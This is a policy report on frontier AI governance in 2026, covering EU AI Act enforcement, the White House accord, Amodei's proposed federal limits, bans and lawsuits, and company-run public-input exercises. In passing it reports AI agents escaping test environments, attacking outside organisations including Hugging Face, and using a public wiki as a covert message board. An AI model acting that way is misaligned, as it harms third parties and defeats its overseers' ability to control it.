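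Meta refused to sign, for the reasons Kaplan gave. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

Under the Code, which Mistral has signed, the company must give the AI Office a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk. It has to publish a summary only where necessary, so signing doesn't guarantee that the public can read the framework Mistral promised at Seoul.

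### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

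According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

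The AI Office prefers to start with less formal methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice". These talks can clear up a misunderstanding faster than a legal case, and companies may speak more frankly in them. However, the public can't see what the AI Office asked for or what it accepted.

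The AI Office also has few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before the office's enforcement powers began. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They had also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the office launched in August 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

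#### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Hugging Face break-in became public shortly before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

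On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Cornelißen, most went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

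In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires. A few days later Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

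In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, since the most demanding duties still rely on what companies report about themselves.

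The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' models broke out during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Others argue that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this broader view, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, even during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law's reach, and OpenAI didn't plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission would have an easier case against a company that lost control of a version of a model it already sold in Europe.

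Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

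## The White House accord and proposals for binding federal limits

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, whereas the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model and California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework. President Donald Trump set up early government testing by executive order in June 2026 and signed a safety accord with six AI companies in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, asked Congress two months later for binding limits, including a government power to stop a company from training a model. Others want Congress to ban the most advanced systems, or want a court to halt their development.

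### Thirty days of early access

The order that Trump signed on 2 June lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, if the developers choose to take part. The White House described a process for sharing "cutting-edge cyber models" so that the government can secure critical infrastructure and improve its own defences (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

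The plans followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find software flaws. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he thought the text might get in the way of America's lead over China.

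The 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry had expected. In August, OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to deciding to release it, and its own staff had full access to the model. Government testers would have about the same amount of time to test a system they had never seen before.

The director of the National Security Agency leads the government in choosing which models to examine, and the government also decides which "trusted partners" get early access. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" this discretion against a company they were fighting with. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered"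 a need for something it had dismantled in its first year.

A company that declines to take part does not break any rule. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would be government overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### The accord's four layers

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text takes up one page and the signatures another. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on the day of the signing, so the title doesn't limit the accord to systems smarter than people.

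Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
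- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already followed several of the recommendations. Some of the others would be an improvement. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded scored zero for internal audit, while the accord asks for both internal and external checks. The accord also covers training, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any release.

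None of the four layers includes a capability threshold, a limit on acceptable risk, or a rule for when a company must delay or stop. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is poor. The auditors report to the board, and the four layers don't provide for sharing their findings with the government or the public. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, are not signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer.

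The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the document was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### The case for self-policing

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

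The best practical argument for their position is that the companies could start work on the four layers the day they signed, while Congress might spend years on a bill and pass one that no longer fitted the technology. A voluntary scheme is also easy to change if an audit method turns out to be useless. Supporters add that heavy rules would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, which was Trump's objection to the May draft.

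Londoño's worry about the June order is also an argument for self-policing. A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block it because the company has annoyed the president. People who distrust the companies still have to consider whether they trust every future administration with that power.

A company also has commercial reasons to be careful. Huang said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and a developer whose agents break into other people's systems may well lose customers, but only if they find out. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee is a sensible response to that kind of failure, because warnings can reach it without going through the executives.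 However, OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, so the accord's committee would need to be more active than that one.

Karpf (2026) had questioned the whole approach twelve days earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He argues that technology companies pursue profit and that regulation changes which choices are profitable. In his view, leaving a few unrestrained companies to race for market share and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The accord calls for companies to be more careful but does little to change what they gain by being first. Supporters would reply that scandals also cost companies money, but the incidents of summer 2026 have so far not stopped investors from putting enormous sums into the companies responsible.

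### Replacing state laws with a national standard

In March 2026, the White House (2026) also recommended that Congress pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. It recommended against creating any new federal body to write AI rules. Existing agencies would deal with AI in their own sectors, with help from industry-led standards.

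One recommendation, aimed at laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, is that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. Under the recommendation, states also should not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

The White House would let states continue to enforce general laws against AI companies, including those that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. States could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, so it would probably survive. It also concerns what OpenAI's own agents did, so the protection against liability for other people's crimes would not obviously apply.

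There is a good argument for a single national standard, because a company trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly follow fifty different testing rules. But the states have not produced fifty rules for frontier models, and New York kept the differences small by rewriting its law to match much of California's. The larger problem is that the White House recommendations, unlike California's law, would not require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The White House asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but a company would owe the public less than it does now in California.

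Congress has not adopted the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, recalls that Trump signed an order about a year earlier to curtail state AI laws, and that both Republican and Democratic states kept passing them. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state rules without a federal law to replace them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei now wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

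Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier safety but would accept more federal control over subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content. At most, he would have a federal frontier law pre-empt state rules on the specific points it covers. This would answer the complaint about conflicting rules and still let states respond to dangers that Congress had missed.

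### How the call to slow down reached Congress

Employees of the AI companies asked for federal help before their chief executives did. In an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of them called on the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, so people who thought it was too early to do so could still support the letter.

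Anthropic had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading developers would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

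Amodei (2026) made the same request on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investment in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

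Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within hours. Huang disagreed, and then "Washington called it a hoax". The White House signed its accord with the companies less than three weeks after the essay appeared. Amodei credits the accord with recommending industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the accord did not include the slowdown.

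### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

**Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Existing rules focus on released products, but a model can misbehave or be stolen before release. Companies would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.

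Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test and audit models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to prevent what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. This partly answers Londoño, because a company could see the grounds for a decision and contest them.

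**Embedded evaluators** would be outsiders with "employee-like access" who work inside companies and check that safety practices operate as described. Amodei models the idea on bank supervision. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds this the most familiar part of the plan, because US bank supervisors already keep examiners on site. But bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas the evaluators now inside AI companies are there by invitation, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. A law could give evaluators the right to stay and to report to a regulator even if the company objected.

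A proposed speed limit would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) gives the suggested wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

**Pacing the frontier.** The government would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reached them without matching progress on safety and security. In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they give a company a reason to make its models safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested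 letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is needed.

Parekh describes the testing and pacing principles together as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a company from training a model even without imminent danger. That would go well beyond California's SB 53. Amodei's outline doesn't yet specify the thresholds, so the agency that set them would decide how strict the law was.

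He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the law. He thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees, since companies' incentives differ from the public's. No company could pay compensation for a catastrophe on the scale its own safety framework describes, as it could for a data breach.

#### What a waiting period would do

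Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each generation of models with the help of its current one, and each new model speeds up the remaining work once the company may use it. If the new model doubles the pace and the wait is 60 days, the company works at the old pace for 60 days and then finishes the other 120 days' worth of work in 60 days, for a total of 120 days. The table shows the time for one generation under different waits.

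| Waiting period | If the new model doubles the pace | If it makes work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The wait slows development only slightly while AI gives modest help with building new models, but slows it much more as that help grows. A company that always uses its latest model to build the next could produce at most four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait, however fast the models become. A 14-day wait would therefore allow very fast self-improvement if models became capable of it.

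The definitions would be hard to write. A company might split one large advance into several smaller ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also find a better training method while doing permitted safety research. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice either than a regulator who read only the company's reports.

### What Anthropic says it already does

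Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends to the competing pressures on AI companies, whose investors want new models quickly. The shorter period can also be fairly defended because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all equally.

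The company has also let in outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei says the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its own models found many of them.

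#### Exactly what the pause covers

Anthropic described three separate delays on 30 November, and some of the coverage ran them together.

| Delay | What it affects | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic judges that its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of the next generation | January 2027 at the earliest |
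| Internal limits | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic limited use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |

The release pause doesn't affect models already on sale or stop Anthropic from training new ones. Its wording covers only "general" release, so Anthropic could still offer limited access to new models, as it first did with Mythos. The company found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It has set no end date for the pause, and it decides for itself when the classifiers have improved enough.

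Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Johnson's article treats this as a delay to a public release, and the headline of Nolan's article refers to a pause in the release of the next model. Readers of either could easily conclude that Anthropic already had a finished model it planned to release in January. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay, and that he will extend it if the company hasn't made enough progress by January.

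Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). His description is fair, and the delay is a larger sacrifice than anything the White House accord requires. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

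Amodei describes all these steps as experiments that he hopes to formalize. None of them is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had not changed by 2 December. The company could therefore drop the 14-day wait without amending that policy or asking its board.

### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks considers the proposed federal limits a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. An established company can afford safety teams, audits and lawyers, so it may welcome expensive rules that keep new competitors out. Anthropic already has the embedded evaluators that the law would require. It would also gain if a government agency slowed its rivals while Anthropic held the lead. The agency would probably have to hire or consult people from the leading companies to understand their models.

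Several parts of the plan weigh against the charge of regulatory capture. Startups far from the frontier would be exempt. The waiting period would apply to any company that had just trained a significantly better model, which at present would often be Anthropic. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would usually ask for one lenient national rule and protection from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither. The charge is more convincing when it concerns the plan's effect on companies just behind the leaders. They would come under the full rules just as they became serious competitors, and a wait imposed on everyone could help preserve the current ranking.

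Other participants in the debate have interests too. Parekh notes that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for AI chips, while capability thresholds would not. Huang, who opposed the September essay, sells those chips, and Amodei also wants tighter export controls on them. This doesn't show that either man is wrong, but it is a good reason for Congress to get advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

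A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called instead for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. As Parekh reads it, their proposal included no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. The limits would satisfy Sacks's objection, but any company could ignore them.

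### Critics who want a ban or a halt

Many of Anthropic's critics think Amodei asks for too little. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to them. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised the company for dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally.

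Mowshowitz disputes the "Race to the Top" that underlies Amodei's plan. In his view, Anthropic's presence at the frontier also draws competitors into a faster race, and the standard it pulls them towards is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right about the standard, a law modelled on Anthropic's practices would make an inadequate standard official. Amodei rejects a halt, arguing that authoritarian states would build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

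#### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in a November article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

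One clear advantage of a ban over the other federal proposals is that elected legislators would decide in public that nobody may build a certain kind of system, instead of asking an agency or a company to judge each model. But somebody would still have to test for the precursor traits, and OpenAI's experience in July showed how badly a developer can underestimate its own model. A list of traits broad enough to allow for such mistakes could cover useful products that people already rely on, while a narrower list could miss a dangerous system.

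In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This ban might be easier to enforce because inspectors could look at how a company does its research as well as what its models can do. Lawmakers would still have to define how much human involvement is enough, since AI already does a good deal of the work at companies such as Anthropic. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek, and again urged a pause and a ban.

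#### The lawsuit

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity.

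Those statements are unusually strong evidence that the companies know about the danger. Anthropic even warned prospective investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can admit that its product is risky without admitting that making it is unlawful. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the state's attorney general. If the nonprofits won, a judge would have to decide, without guidance from a statute, which models counted as the most advanced and what would make it safe to resume.

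The suit could also discourage companies from speaking candidly about their products, because warnings give their opponents evidence and make the companies easier to sue. SB 53 likewise gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

### Who would set the limit, and where the public comes in

None of these proposals includes a citizens' assembly or a public vote on how much risk to accept. The public would mostly take part through the officials it elects.

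| Proposal | Who would set the limit | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No limit; officials led by the NSA director choose which models to examine | Presidential elections |
| White House accord | Each company | None |
| White House plan for pre-emption | Congress, with existing agencies and industry standards | Congressional elections; less influence through state legislatures |
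| Amodei's plan | An agency under a law passed by Congress; states could be stricter | Congressional and state elections; lawsuits over harm |
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | No body named | None named |
| Employees' letter | Governments working together | Through national governments |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, with a new department | Congressional elections |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | A judge | Nonprofits bring the case |

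The elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. But Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding him would require many Republican votes.

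An election is also a crude way to set a safety threshold, because a vote against a party's position on data centres does not show whether the voter prefers a 14-day wait or a 90-day one. Congress will work out such details in hearings and private meetings, where the industry is well represented. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after closed-door briefings with two House committees.

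Voters have had a more direct effect on data centres. Parekh reports that candidates who promised tougher rules for these facilities won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The White House's pre-emption plan would let states keep their zoning powers. If Congress adopted it, local people could still refuse data centres where companies train frontier models, but their state could not regulate how companies develop those models.

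## Public input organised by AI companies

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have between them asked several thousand people how AI models should behave. Most of the questions were about what chatbots should say, remember or refuse to do, and one exercise covered which risks people worried about most. In their main exercises, the companies did not ask where a capability threshold should lie, how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or whether to release a particular model.

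### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from a written list of principles called a constitution. The company chose the original principles itself, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, trained a model on principles from the public instead. Anthropic announced the experiment in October 2023, four weeks after publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy.

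A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. The other 42 percent might have been screened out, even though AI can affect people who have never taken an interest in it.

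Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could write a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Moderators removed, among others, proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them.

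#### Scoring agreement across groups

The researchers used software to sort participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and scored each statement by "group-aware consensus". They estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with the statement, then multiplied these probabilities to get the score. With a simple vote count, a large group could have outvoted a smaller one every time.

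The software found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports elsewhere. If 90 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60 percent support in each group scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a simple count, the first statement would win, with about 65 percent support against 60 percent. Multiplying reverses the result because strong support in one group can't make up for rejection by the other.

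Neither statement would have entered the constitution, because the lowest score among those included was 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85 percent support in both groups, but not with less than 72 percent in either. The researchers set this cut-off by working down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable and the training would work without changes. This was sensible experimental design, but it meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

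The scoring also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 85 percent in each of three groups would give a score of only 0.61, so the same level of support would no longer be enough. Because the experiment's two groups reflect voting patterns, a minority spread thinly across both gets no special protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, presents the experiment as pointing towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. It also favours statements that nearly everyone accepts, which often settle the fewest real disputes.

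#### How the public's model compared

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, a model writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers like the one picked. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same.

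The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and focused more on what an AI should do than on what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
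| Helpfulness, as a rating from human comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as a rating from human comparisons | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and only barely. A 22-point lead on this scale means winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It also gave more substantial answers to some contentious questions. When asked, for example, whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

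The experiment is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers could not directly measure whether it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although people who agree that an AI should be honest and kind may disagree about which matters more.

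When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights based on this research. The experiment therefore had a small influence on a product, but it did not affect the safety policy Anthropic had just published. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into companies' organisational or governance decisions, and worry that their work could distract from it.

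### Which risks worry people most

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise closest in subject to a safety framework. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population, ranked concerns about AI. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant it agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

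Participants chose how to end a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. A website showed them two endings at a time and they picked the one they preferred. After moderation there were 136 endings, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, who wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked ending was that people should understand AI fully and not rely on something they don't understand. The second was that there should be sufficient regulation, and the lowest-ranked was to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

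The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, ahead of every specific type of risk. Misuse ranked fourth, and dangers from advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", ranked sixth.

A ranking shows which concern people put first but not how much danger they would tolerate. Someone who ranks misuse above job losses has not said whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic attack would be acceptable, or what benefit would justify it. The organisers also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, including one saying that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was reasonable for an exercise meant to help design tests of existing models, but it meant that participants could not vote on the most far-reaching objection.

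Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One said that satellite navigation had made people stop memorising routes, and feared that chatbots would make them lose the ability to think critically. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended testing for overreliance, monitoring models after release and creating permanent forums for public input. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation but mostly listed work it was already doing.

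OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework two months after the project's report. The current version does not include overreliance, the concern participants ranked highest, among its tracked risks or research categories, so it has no threshold or safeguards for it. OpenAI could fairly reply that the framework covers sudden, severe harm rather than a slow loss of skills.

### OpenAI's grants

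In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and test a democratic process for setting rules for AI. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, how it should describe public figures' views, and whom an image generator should show when asked for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own questions. The results would not bind OpenAI, which said the experiments would complement government regulation, not replace it.

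OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what the ten winners, chosen from nearly 1,000 teams, had learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that more than 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But in each session, a small group thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions and was outvoted. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online also tended to be more optimistic about AI, so an online panel may accept more from AI than the wider public would.

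#### A team that let participants set the agenda

Chatham House, a British think tank, ran one of the ten projects with the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,000 people proposed and voted on priorities for governing AI. They were therefore freer to raise questions about risk and control than participants in the other exercises.

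Participants agreed more often when the subject was general. In the agenda-setting round, at least 70 percent of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. A group of young people then considered how far AI should adapt to local cultures, and only 2 of their 51 statements reached 70 percent agreement. In a separate group in Taiwan, which considered a related question, 43 of 75 statements did. High agreement on broad principles is therefore a poor guide to what people will say about a specific rule, and public support for "safe AI" may not translate into support for a particular threshold.

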